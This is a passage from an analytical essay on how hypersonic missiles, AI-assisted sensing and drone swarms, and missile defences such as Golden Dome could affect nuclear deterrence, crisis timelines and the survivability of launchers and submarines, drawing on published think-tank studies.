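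In a later study, *Hypersonic Cruise Missiles* (2024), Wright and Tracy started from the X-51A and assumed a more efficient engine and up to three and a half times as much fuel. They limited the total weight to 2,300 kg so that a fighter aircraft could carry the missile. The improved missile could fly 1,030 km in 12.8 minutes. A ballistic missile of the same weight, with a warhead that can manoeuvre as it descends, would cover that distance in about 7 minutes.

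The 18-minute cruise missile in the table is therefore hypothetical. Wright and Tracy estimate that an engine-powered flight of 2,000 km would need more than a tonne of fuel and almost certainly a redesigned vehicle. Published claims about real missiles vary widely. Wright and Tracy cite reports that Russia's Tsirkon flies about 400 km at Mach 5 to 6, while Montgomery and Yoshihara give its advertised performance as 600 miles at Mach 9. If Tsirkon burns jet fuel, its scramjet could not sustain Mach 9.

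### Why armed forces want them anyway

If ballistic missiles are at least as fast, the case for hypersonic weapons has to rest on something other than speed. White (2026) makes that case in *The imperative for hypersonic strike weapons and counterhypersonic defenses*, written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute. Michael White ran the Pentagon's hypersonics office from 2018 to 2023, a period that included the dispute over the HTV-2.

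White argues that the United States has relied on subsonic weapons, which suit a war that unfolds over hours and days. China and Russia can now attack American bases and ships within minutes, and their air defences can stop many slower missiles. American forces therefore need weapons that can destroy launchers, air defences and command posts from a distance before the enemy makes full use of them. The US Army's new glider has a range of about 1,700 miles (2,700 km). At 2.5 km per second, it would cover that distance in 18 minutes, while a subsonic missile would take three hours.

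This is compatible with Tracy and Wright's results, because White mostly compares hypersonic weapons with subsonic ones. But the Chinese weapons that White says have compressed the battlefield include the DF-21 and DF-26. These are ballistic missiles, and they would have taken away much of the lost time even if China had never built a glider.

White also expects hypersonic weapons to give a president another option short of nuclear weapons. That could help keep a war non-nuclear, but the government under attack may see a threat to its nuclear forces. The speed that White values shortens the attack cycle, and a weapon that can hit a conventional launcher before it moves might also hit one of China's mobile nuclear launchers.

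White discloses that Lockheed Martin, RTX and GE Aerospace helped to fund the report, and that Lockheed Martin and GE are also clients of White's consultancy. All three companies have a commercial interest in the weapons the report recommends buying. That is a reason to check its claims about urgency and numbers, but it does not affect the arithmetic on flight times.

### Where is it going, and what is it carrying?

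The target and warhead ambiguity that Johnson describes can shorten deliberation even when satellites give full warning. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, computers can predict fairly closely where its warhead will land, but a glider could still turn towards any of several targets. Officers can rule some of them out as it slows and descends, but waiting to do so leaves the president less time to decide. If the assessment in Blair's timeline took three minutes longer, the president would have four minutes to deliberate instead of seven.

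Turning shortens a glider's range, which limits this uncertainty. Wright and Tracy modelled a glider with a range of about 660 km. A 30-degree turn over three minutes reduced the distance it could travel by about 15 per cent, and a 60-degree turn by about 40 per cent. The same turns shortened the range of a comparable hypersonic cruise missile by only 3 and 11 per cent, largely because it flies more slowly. For the intercontinental glider, Tracy and Wright estimate that when the newer satellites could no longer detect it, it could travel at most another 400 km forward or 200 km to the side. The area it could still reach would be about the size of Pennsylvania and might include both a city and a missile base.

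Knowing a weapon's target would not reveal whether its warhead is nuclear. Russia says its Avangard glider is nuclear, while all the American hypersonic programmes are for conventional weapons. China has been less clear, and the main example is the DF-17 missile with its DF-ZF glider. Saalman described countries in East Asia as increasingly hedging over whether such weapons would be nuclear or conventional. Saalman's *Factoring Russia into the US–Chinese Equation on Hypersonic Glide Vehicles*, which drew on 872 Chinese-language texts, treated the payload, targets and range of China's future gliders as matters Beijing had yet to decide.

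This problem is older than gliders. In the early 2000s the Pentagon proposed putting conventional warheads on a few Trident submarine missiles, which normally carry nuclear ones. Members of Congress objected that Russia or another country might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. The Pentagon suggested different bases, unusual flight paths and advance notice to other nuclear powers, but did not persuade the sceptics. A glider's distinctive path might even help a defender identify an American weapon as conventional, if the defender believed that the United States had no nuclear version.

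The uncertainty is most pressing for a government that would launch its silo-based missiles before they could be destroyed, but only in response to a nuclear attack on the silos. It would need to determine within minutes whether the incoming weapons were nuclear and whether they were aimed at the silos.

### What AI could add to guidance

Johnson expects AI to help a glider change course in flight, although it would not make the glider faster. According to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, operators program much of a glider's manoeuvring before launch. A planned route may be hard to predict, but a glider following it cannot respond to an interceptor that appears along the way. Researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics propose using neural networks, software that learns patterns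 from examples, to help gliders avoid interceptors.

The forces on a glider change constantly with its speed, height and angle, and calculating the best turn from the full equations may take too long in flight. A neural network trained on many simulated flights could produce a good approximation almost at once. But it might fail in conditions missing from the simulations, and engineers cannot fully reproduce long hypersonic flights on the ground.

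Lora Saalman's paper on neural networks in Chinese gliders appeared in a December 2018 white paper sponsored by the US Defense Department (EastWest Institute, *Dr. Saalman Contributes to White Paper on AI in China*, 2019). Saalman then wrote a chapter on the subject for the 2019 Stockholm collection. In the introduction to that collection, Saalman argued that such research was already affecting how states prepare for war. The possibility that AI could improve reconnaissance, speed, precision and manoeuvre enough to defeat a second strike had encouraged them to adopt faster means of retaliation, Saalman wrote.

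There is still little public evidence that anyone has put such software into a missile. Air University (2026), the US Air Force's centre for military education, followed up on the Nanjing research in August. It links that work to Chinese claims that the country's gliders have become better at getting through defences, but doubts how far the Chinese military has built the technology into the DF-17 and the longer-range DF-27.

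Defenders can use AI as well. Researchers at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy said their software could estimate a glider's path towards its target and begin a response three minutes ahead, according to The Star's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI* (2022). If it works against real missiles, it would give officers back some of the time they lose working out the target. A glider that chose its turns during flight would be harder to predict than one following a fixed plan, so each side's software would partly offset the other's, but satellites could still see the launch.

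### Would hypersonic weapons lead to nuclear use?

Evan Montgomery and Toshi Yoshihara of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington defence research institute, asked how hypersonic weapons might lead to nuclear war between the United States and China. They doubt that short warning, or uncertainty about a missile's target or warhead, would be enough to cause one, because the major powers already have other missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and a leader with very little time might freeze instead of firing. They conclude that a rational government would probably retaliate with nuclear weapons only if it feared losing its ability to do so later, or needed to limit the damage from further attacks.

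They therefore look for threats that could disarm a country or "decapitate" it by destroying its leadership and command system. Their Cold War example is the Pershing II, a fast, accurate nuclear missile that the United States deployed in Europe in the 1980s. Soviet leaders feared it could paralyse their command system and leave their land-based missiles exposed to a second wave. Mikhail Gorbachev later called it "a pistol held to our head". This fear contributed to a treaty that banned such missiles, so a loss of warning does not always make war more likely.

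Montgomery and Yoshihara consider three ways hypersonic weapons might lead to nuclear use, and find none very plausible. First, American missiles might destroy part of China's nuclear force during a conventional war and push Beijing to use the rest, but a larger Chinese arsenal would be less vulnerable. Second, Chinese missiles might cripple American forces in the Pacific and push Washington to use nuclear weapons. Montgomery and Yoshihara expect China's larger arsenal to reduce this risk too, because the United States could attack more conventional targets in China without making Beijing fear for its deterrent. Third, Chinese nuclear gliders might strike American command posts without warning, but China does not appear to have enough weapons to disable the whole American nuclear force as well.

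They worry more about nuclear weapons for use within the region. China is adding gliders to a large force of medium- and intermediate-range missiles, many of which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, and the United States has few comparable nuclear weapons in Asia. In a war over Taiwan, Beijing might threaten a limited nuclear strike to keep American forces out. The danger comes from China having more options for limited nuclear use, which ballistic missiles provide as much as gliders do.

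Events since 2023 have partly supported their reasoning. China, whose arsenal they put at about 350 warheads, now has about 620. But they assume that governments act rationally and judge their own vulnerability correctly, so their assessment is less reassuring if a leader with two minutes left misreads a confused radar picture. They also assume that a larger arsenal is safer, but extra warheads protect China's ability to retaliate only if enough of its launchers and submarines stay hidden.

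## Could AI help find and destroy hidden missiles and submarines?

Missile silos cannot move, so an attacker can learn their positions years in advance. They used to be hard to destroy because long-range missiles were inaccurate. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and about a 90 per cent chance three decades later. A country that wants to be sure it can retaliate after an attack therefore depends more on mobile launchers and submarines, which survive by being hard to find. AI could make them easier to find, because the search partly involves sorting through more data than people can read.

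### How launchers and submarines hide

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on trucks. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that crews can hide the launchers under nets, in tunnels and beneath bridges, and move them in short bursts at night or under cloud.

But launchers rarely travel alone. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016), guards need their own vehicles, and most countries keep the warhead crew apart from the launch crew to prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. These groups have to communicate, and an attacker could listen in, or follow the vehicles with drones, satellites and hacked security cameras.

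Submarines are better hidden. Radar does not work through seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and the sea is full of other noise. Ballistic-missile submarines are about 170 metres long, yet a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) compares how the three largest nuclear powers protect their submarines. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Chinese and Russian submarines would have to pass American and allied sensors to get there, so they mostly patrol close to home in areas analysts call bastions, which their own ships, aircraft and air defences protect.

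### From search to strike

The attack cycle has five steps, and an attacker must finish all of them before the target moves away or fires.

| Step | Against a launcher | Against a submarine | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Scan roads and forests from above | Listen across a patrol area | Sort data faster and point sensors at likely places |
| Recognition | Tell a launcher from a lorry or decoy | Tell a submarine from background noise | Pick out faint or partial patterns |
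| Tracking | Follow it between hiding places | Follow it quietly for weeks | Combine reports and coordinate drones |
| Decision | Judge whether the evidence is good enough | Judge whether the evidence is good enough | Rank targets and prepare plans |
| Strike | Hit it before it moves | Hit it before it fires | Correct a weapon's course in flight |

AI helps most with search and recognition. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of photographs for training software to recognise them.

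Even very good recognition software produces many false alarms, because launchers are so rare. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other large vehicles, and the software recognises 99 per cent of the launchers but mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher. It would flag 99 launchers and about 1,000 ordinary vehicles. If the attacker checked each flagged vehicle with a second sensor that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes, about 98 launchers and one ordinary vehicle would remain.

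Sensor fusion is appealing because it combines evidence from cameras, radar, intercepted radio and other sources. It works much less well if the sensors make the same mistakes, which good decoys are designed to cause. The nonproliferation researcher Jeffrey Lewis asked in Inside Science whether anyone could combine so much data very reliably and still deliver it in time for people to act.

### Racing a moving launcher

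Once an attacker loses sight of a launcher, the area where the launcher might be grows with the square of the time. A launcher that drives at speed *v* for time *t* can be anywhere in a circle of area π(*vt*)². At 40 km/h it can travel 10 km in 15 minutes, so the circle covers about 314 km². If the attack cycle is cut from 15 minutes to five, the launcher can travel only 3.3 km and the circle covers about 35 km², a ninth of the area. These figures are upper limits because a heavy truck mostly has to stay on roads.

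A nuclear attacker could try to destroy everything in the circle. Winter-Levy says most unclassified studies assume this kind of bombardment. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within an illustrative radius of 3 km, it would cover about 28 km². The attacker would need at least 12 warheads for the larger circle, but perhaps only two for the smaller one.

A non-nuclear attacker cannot do this. A conventional warhead that destroyed any launcher within 50 metres would cover less than a hundredth of a square kilometre, so covering even the smaller circle would take more than 4,000 warheads. The attacker has to know where the launcher is when the weapon arrives, which means either watching it continuously or using a weapon that can search for it.

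AI alone could not cut a 15-minute cycle to five minutes if most of that time was flight time. Suppose that finding the launcher and deciding to attack take five minutes, and the missile's flight takes 10. If software cut the first part to one minute, the launcher could still drive more than 7 km, and the circle it could be in would shrink only to about 169 km². To shorten the flight, the attacker needs a faster missile or one fired from closer. Even a glider that averages 2.5 km per second takes five minutes to cover 750 km, so at that range a five-minute cycle would leave no time to find the target or decide to attack. Hypersonic missiles and AI are therefore more threatening together than either is alone, because AI can shorten the search and the decision while faster missiles shorten the flight.

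Continuous watching would remove much of the problem, but it is hard to do from space. RAND's *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* describes radar that can pick out every vehicle moving above a set speed, but a launcher disappears from that kind of display when it parks. Li's *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (2007) questioned whether a space radar system then proposed by the United States could track China's DF-31 launchers persistently. Li still did not consider the launchers safe, because the American nuclear arsenal was so large, and an attacker with enough nuclear warheads can make up for poor tracking.

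### What a swarm adds, and what limits it

Drones can stay over an area, while a satellite only passes over it. A swarm can divide the area among its drones, which share what they detect. If one spots a possible launcher, nearby drones can view it from other angles while the rest spread out to cover the gap. An armed drone can then attack immediately, which removes most of the flight time between finding the target and hitting it.

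For example, a drone that flies at 100 km/h and can recognise a launcher within a strip 1 km wide searches 100 km² an hour. It would need more than three hours to cover the 314 km² circle, and by then the launcher could be over 100 km away. Twenty drones could cover the circle in about nine minutes. The launcher could still drive another 6 km in that time, so the drones would do best to start at the edges and work inwards.

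The idea is older than modern AI. After American pilots struggled to find Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 1991, the US Air Force researched a weapon called LOCAAS. According to Breaking Defense, it was a metre-long, jet-powered missile that could search for particular kinds of vehicle with a laser sensor and attack them.

Range is the main obstacle for small drones. At 100 km/h, a swarm would take ten hours to reach a target 1,000 km inland, so something has to carry it closer. A large aircraft could do that if it survived the air defences. Agents could also smuggle drones in, as Ukraine did to attack Russian bombers, although parked bombers are much easier to find than dispersed launchers. Power is a related problem, because a heavier battery leaves a small drone with less capacity for sensors and explosives.

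Jamming can disrupt the cooperation that makes a drone swarm useful. If an enemy blocks the radio links, drones with recognition software on board can keep searching, but they can't tell one another which areas they have covered or confirm what they have found. Jamming satellite navigation could also send them to the wrong place. Even when the drones can coordinate, their cameras can't see into tunnels.

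### Searching for a submarine

The standard formula for a random search shows how the size of the ocean protects submarines:

*P* = 1 − exp(−*WVt*/*A*)

*P* is the probability of detecting the submarine at least once, *W* is the width of the strip the searcher sweeps, *V* is the searcher's speed, *t* is its search time and *A* is the area in which the submarine might be. If the submarine stayed still, the searcher could sweep the area in parallel rows and be sure of finding it. A moving submarine can move into water that has already been searched, so the probability rises more and more slowly as the search continues and never reaches 100 per cent.

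Stefanick gives the example of an American search for five Chinese submarines in a bastion of 3 million km². The example assumes that each Chinese submarine patrols its own region of 600,000 km² and that the Americans know the boundaries of all five regions. It also assumes that two American attack submarines search each region at 10 km/h, detect everything within 10 km on either side and never have a false alarm. Each pair therefore sweeps 400 km² an hour.

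If the Chinese submarines stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they moved at a few kilometres an hour, it would take about 180 days to reach a 95 per cent chance of detecting each one. These assumptions are very generous to the Americans, because they include nobody trying to stop the search. Even so, it would occupy ten of the US Navy's roughly 50 attack submarines, which the navy would also need for the rest of the war.

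Underwater drones are cheaper than attack submarines, so a navy could send more of them. The table compares two attack submarines with 100 drones over a 30-day search for one missile submarine. The drone figures are illustrative and based on each drone sweeping a strip 2 km wide at 5 km/h. The last row uses an area of 10 million km², which is only part of the ocean open to an American submarine.

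| Searchers | Area | Area swept per hour | Chance of detection in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 attack submarines | 600,000 km² | 400 km² | 38% |
| 100 drones | 600,000 km² | 1,000 km² | 70% |
| 100 drones | 10 million km² | 1,000 km² | 7% |

AI would mainly increase *W*, by helping each drone recognise fainter sounds. If it doubled the width of the strip, the chance of detection would rise from 70 to 91 per cent in the bastion, and from 7 to 13 per cent in the larger area. Better AI would therefore threaten China's submarines well before it threatened America's.

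Drones may lack the endurance for even this search, because each would have to travel 3,600 km in a month. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of a large drone with an advanced hydrogen and oxygen power source that could travel about 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h, but only 560 km at 19 km/h. Diesel engines would take a drone further, but they are noisy.

### Why one detection is not enough

To carry out a disarming attack, the attacker would have to know the locations of all the submarines at the same time. With 100 drones in each of the five regions, the chance of detecting all five submarines at least once during the month would be only about 17 per cent. Many of those detections would also be out of date. A day after being detected, a submarine moving at 10 km/h can be anywhere within 240 km of where it was detected, an area of about 180,000 km².

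The attacker has to follow each submarine after finding it. Passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a sound but not a reliable distance. To work out the distance, the follower has to manoeuvre, and to do that secretly it must be quieter than its target and at least as fast. American submarines managed this during parts of the Cold War, when Soviet submarines were noisier. According to Lieber and Press, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Stefanick thinks it very unlikely that the United States will regain so large an advantage over Russia or China.

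Drones could take turns following the submarine, each handing over to the next before its power ran out. But nobody knows where the submarine will go, so the next drone must always be within signalling range. Stefanick assumes that drones can signal to each other over 10 km, which is already optimistic. Covering 10 million km² at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus more in transit and repair. Drones that could travel farther would not reduce the number, because the spacing depends on how far they can communicate without giving themselves away. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that drones could instead exchange data at undersea stations or surface to report, but either would interrupt the chase.

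False alarms are another problem. Software has to judge thousands or millions of times an hour whether a sound is a submarine. As with Schelling's warning systems, greater sensitivity brings more false reports. Several false reports together can look like the track of a real submarine, and each new report may fit more than one track. Stefanick explains that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. AI can make better use of the data, but it can't recover information lost to noise.

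A country can also search for the submarines that are hunting its own. If China's seabed sensors detect American submarines three times as often as those submarines detect Chinese ones, China has a 75 per cent chance of making the first detection. China can raise that chance by installing more sensors, which is easier near its own coast than across an ocean. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its follower past friendly sensors, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

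Satellites cannot yet overcome these problems. Lasers can shine some way into the sea but not through thick cloud, a serious drawback over places like the Taiwan Strait, where cloud cover averages between 50 and nearly 80 per cent. Radar can sometimes detect the disturbance that a fast, shallow submarine leaves on the surface, but missile submarines patrol slowly and at depth.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar would improve submarine detection. Sanchez calls that improvement "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

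China is nevertheless investing heavily in this field. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that China's undersea expansion was arguably the most consequential since the Cold War. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a Chinese plan for five layers of sensors, from the seabed to space, across the western Pacific. Such a network could make those waters dangerous for American attack submarines, which could help China's missile submarines survive. It is a smaller threat to American missile submarines, which can patrol elsewhere.

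### Is hiding getting harder?

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to find and destroy. States have protected these forces by hardening them, hiding them and building many of them. Lieber and Press argue that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, better sensors are making hiding less effective, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to destroy. They contrast the failed hunt for Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 with the United States' current abilities, which include better radar satellites, drones, autonomous ground sensors, and computers that process and send data much faster. They conclude that further nuclear cuts could be dangerous because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy. They also want the United States to improve its own counterforce weapons.

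Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. The later work by Stefanick and Sanchez supports that objection, but it does much less to answer Lieber and Press's arguments about mobile launchers, or about countries with small fleets and noisy submarines.

Israel's campaign against Iran in 2025 is better evidence about launchers than the Scud hunt, because Israel had more at stake and had spent years preparing. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports Israel's claim to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force. That was enough to reduce Iran's missile attacks sharply, but leaving two-thirds of the launchers intact would be a disaster against a nuclear-armed state.

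Recent writing about AI makes a stronger claim than Lieber and Press did. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (also published by the Foundation for American Innovation) says an attacker must simultaneously prevent a launch on warning, destroy all submarines within minutes of one another, and destroy the mobile launchers. It accepts that this has been nearly impossible but warns that a large enough lead in AI could change that. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale expects AI to speed up the research needed to design and build the necessary weapons. If so, the greatest danger might come from sensors that haven't been invented yet, which studies of today's technology would miss.

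Trinkunas and Lin are more cautious. They think AI-enabled surveillance, drone swarms and very fast missiles could together put even the most survivable forces at "some additional risk". They add that an attacker might be more tempted to use non-nuclear weapons, hoping the victim would hesitate to respond with nuclear ones.

Defenders have many ways to respond that don't require matching the attacker's AI, and some are cheap. Lalwani mentions nets over roads and dummy launchers, and Winter-Levy adds faster trucks. In the 40 km/h example, a launcher that drove at 60 km/h would more than double the area the attacker had to cover. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker.

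In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI can help the side that is hiding as well as the side that is searching. A defender can use it to plan decoys, false radio traffic and misleading movements that support one another. If a dummy launcher looks right, gives off the right heat and has a convincing convoy, fusing data from more sensors may only make the attacker more confident in the wrong answer. Software trained to recognise launchers from parade photographs might also miss one disguised in a new way.

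The attacker needs near-perfect results. If it had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, the chance of destroying them all would be less than 1 per cent. Even a 99 per cent chance per launcher would give only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. In practice the outcomes would not be independent. A stolen copy of the defender's plans could expose every launcher at once, or one unexpected disguise could save dozens. But the attacker would not know which situation it faced, because nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole nuclear force. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay that takes rapid AI progress seriously, concludes that a disarming strike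 might become possible but not certain enough to be worth the risk.

All these replies assume that defenders have time to adapt. Lalwani concedes that very sudden progress in AI could change the assessment. Software can improve quickly, but an attacker would still have to build thousands of sensors and weapons and put many of them in or near enemy territory, where the enemy would have a good chance of noticing them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes hiding and hunting as two systems that evolve together. The danger would be greatest when the hunters had improved and the hiders had not yet caught up, or feared that they had not.

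*Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026) describes a wider disagreement behind this debate. American planners want to be able to destroy enough enemy weapons to limit the damage the United States would suffer in a nuclear war. Critics think this is futile because China and Russia can and will do what is needed to keep their forces survivable, including building more weapons. If the critics are right, better technology for finding missiles and submarines could cause an arms race even if it never makes a successful first strike possible.

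### How many Chinese missiles would survive?

China is the hardest case for the optimists, because its retaliatory force has never been secure by American or Soviet standards. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, modelled a Soviet nuclear attack on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in every case. Wu still thinks China's weapons deterred its rivals, which suggests that Beijing needs much less certainty than Western theory requires.

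In an earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu called the principle "first strike uncertainty". China can deter a first strike without being sure that it could retaliate, as long as the attacker has enough doubt about destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. By this standard, AI could be destabilising long before it made a perfect strike possible, by making American leaders more confident of success.

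CSIS used Wu's model to estimate what would survive an American attack on China's forces in 2025 and 2035. It expected no silo missiles to survive in 2025, and no more than two or three in 2035. Few mobile missiles would survive a surprise attack in peacetime, because most would be in their garrisons. If China had put its force on high alert first, up to 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads might survive an attack in the 2030s.

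CSIS also doubts that China's submarines would survive. China normally keeps one of its six Type 094 missile submarines on patrol, and CSIS considers them far noisier than American or Russian ones. Stefanick is less sure. Chinese sources claim that newer versions are quieter, and a retired US naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the United States could not count on finding them in a crisis.

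These estimates are less alarming about non-nuclear weapons than they first appear, because the attacks in the model are nuclear. CSIS points out that American conventional cruise missiles lack the range to reach silos deep inside China, and that the United States might already have used up many of them in a war. Drones and aircraft could wait over the launchers' hiding places only if the United States controlled the sky, which it could not count on. A nuclear attack would also have a drawback, because it would use warheads that the United States wants to keep in reserve against Russia.

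Even so, the results show how a threat to the missiles' survival can create pressure to act quickly. China's silo missiles would be useful for retaliation mainly if Beijing launched them on warning of an attack. Its mobile missiles would be much safer if they left their garrisons early in a crisis, but American officers might mistake that for preparation to attack. Thirty warheads could devastate American cities, but they are few enough that supporters of missile defence could hope to stop them.

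## Why does missile defence add to the pressure to act early?

A missile defence system can look offensive even though it can only shoot down missiles, because it could intercept those that survived a first strike. By CSIS's estimate, China might have fewer than 30 warheads left after such a strike.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American defence research group, outlines the argument that a rival might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis if it thought the United States might feel safe enough from retaliation to start a nuclear war. Testimony from the Carnegie Endowment (2021) argued, for a similar reason, that defending the American homeland against missiles makes nuclear escalation more likely.

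### One hundred missiles and a defence that stops 80 per cent

Suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and its rival has a defence that stops 80 per cent of the missiles fired at it. If the country fires all 100, then 20 get through. If the rival has already destroyed 90 on the ground, only two of the remaining 10 get through.

Both sides do better by striking first. By doing so, the defended side reduces the number of warheads that hit it from 20 to two. The other side can hit its opponent with 20 warheads if it fires early but only two if it waits, so it has a reason to launch on warning even if it would much rather avoid a war.

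A first strike would also reduce the damage tenfold without any defence, from 100 warheads to 10, but adding a defence can make the remaining damage low enough for leaders to contemplate. Suppose the defended side's leaders would risk up to five nuclear explosions. Without a defence, a first strike would be pointless because 10 warheads would still land. With the defence, only two would. If the leaders would accept 25 explosions, the defence would be enough without a first strike. If they would accept none, even a first strike and the defence together would not be enough. The defence therefore adds most to the incentive to strike first when it can reduce the damage from the surviving warheads, but not from the full force, to a level the leaders would accept.

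The example assumes that the defence stops the same share of a large attack as of a small one, that it never runs out of interceptors, and that the attacker uses no decoys. The table shows how many warheads land if those assumptions change. The limited defence has 100 interceptors and fires two at each target, so it can engage only 50 targets.

| Defence | All 100 missiles fired | 10 surviving missiles fired |
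|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 |
| Stops 80% of any attack | 20 | 2 |
| Stops 80% of up to 50 targets | 60 | 2 |
| Same limit, but each missile releases nine perfect decoys | 96 | 6 |

A limited stock of interceptors makes the first strike more valuable, because striking first now reduces the damage from 60 warheads to two. With decoys, however, the 10 surviving missiles land six warheads, which is more than these leaders would risk.

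In *Diverging Objectives*, Russell ran a fuller simulation of how many Russian warheads would get through American defences. In one scenario, Russia would probably lose confidence in its ability to retaliate, and Russell expects instability to follow.

### What AI adds to a defence

The United States is building a much larger defence, Golden Dome, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, says the system needs AI to combine data from many sensors, choose the best interceptor for each threat and check whether the interceptor hit, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026).

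Tracking is the simplest of these jobs. Each radar or satellite observes only part of a missile's flight, and software can join the parts into one track. Delay matters most against a glider, because at 3 km per second it travels 30 km in ten seconds and may also turn.

Telling warheads from decoys is harder. In space there is no air to slow a light balloon, so it follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The atmosphere separates them on the way down, but by then the warhead is about to land. Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome ‘affordability’ hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform, AI* (2026) reported that in early 2026 a Pentagon technology office asked companies for sensors that could distinguish warheads from debris and decoys earlier in flight. Software might detect small differences in temperature or spin, but it needs examples to learn from, and the United States probably has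 few recordings of Russian or Chinese decoys in flight. An enemy could also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like a decoy.

AI can also help a defence use fewer interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of hitting, so two fired at the same missile have about an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. Firing two at once at each of 10 missiles uses 20 interceptors. Firing one at each, checking the results and firing again only at the four or five that survived uses about 15. This works only if the defence can check and fire again before the missiles get past, and faster software helps it do so in time.

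### Why the timing forces automation

Interceptors in orbit are meant to hit a missile during its boost phase, while its engines are still burning and before it can release decoys. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of programmes for Congress, says that phase lasts three to five minutes.

In Blair's timeline, a satellite detects a launch after one minute, and early-warning teams take three more to assess it. Suppose the missile's engines burn for four minutes and an interceptor must hit it before they stop. If the nearest interceptor is 500 km away and averages 5 km per second, its flight takes 100 seconds. The defenders then have 80 seconds after detection to confirm the launch, predict the missile's path and decide to fire. If the engines burn for only three minutes, the defenders have 20 seconds, which is too little time to brief a president.

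Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, therefore argues that machines must run the whole battle without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Guetlein wants operators to be able to choose the level of automation, "from none to fully automated", and expects them to choose more as a fight speeds up. For boost-phase interception, they would have to choose before the first launch, which is a form of pre-delegation. Mid-flight interception leaves people many more minutes to take part.

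A machine that wrongly fires an interceptor does far less harm than one that wrongly launches a nuclear missile, but it could still start a crisis. If an interceptor destroyed a Chinese satellite launcher or test missile just after take-off, that would be an attack on China, and Beijing might think a larger one was under way.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

Trump's order called for a defence against missile attacks from any country, including Russia and China. Guetlein announced narrower priorities in September 2026. Golden Dome will concentrate on "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by the summer of 2028, links existing defences. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

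The orbiting interceptors are at the prototype stage. Space Systems Command's *Space Force’s Space Based Interceptor Program to Counter Growing Speed and Maneuverability* lists 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, and schedules a demonstration for 2028. By August 2026, the companies had passed the first of four rounds of tests, which covered designs and components. Flight tests begin in 2027. Guetlein says the Pentagon will decide on production only after all four rounds, and only if the interceptors are affordable.

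Two large tests, one of them at White Sands in New Mexico in June, have checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said in November that the command system "passed with flying colors", but the Pentagon has released few details. The tracking satellites are another risk. In *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), the congressional watchdog GAO called on the agency developing the satellites to be more realistic about whether it can deliver.

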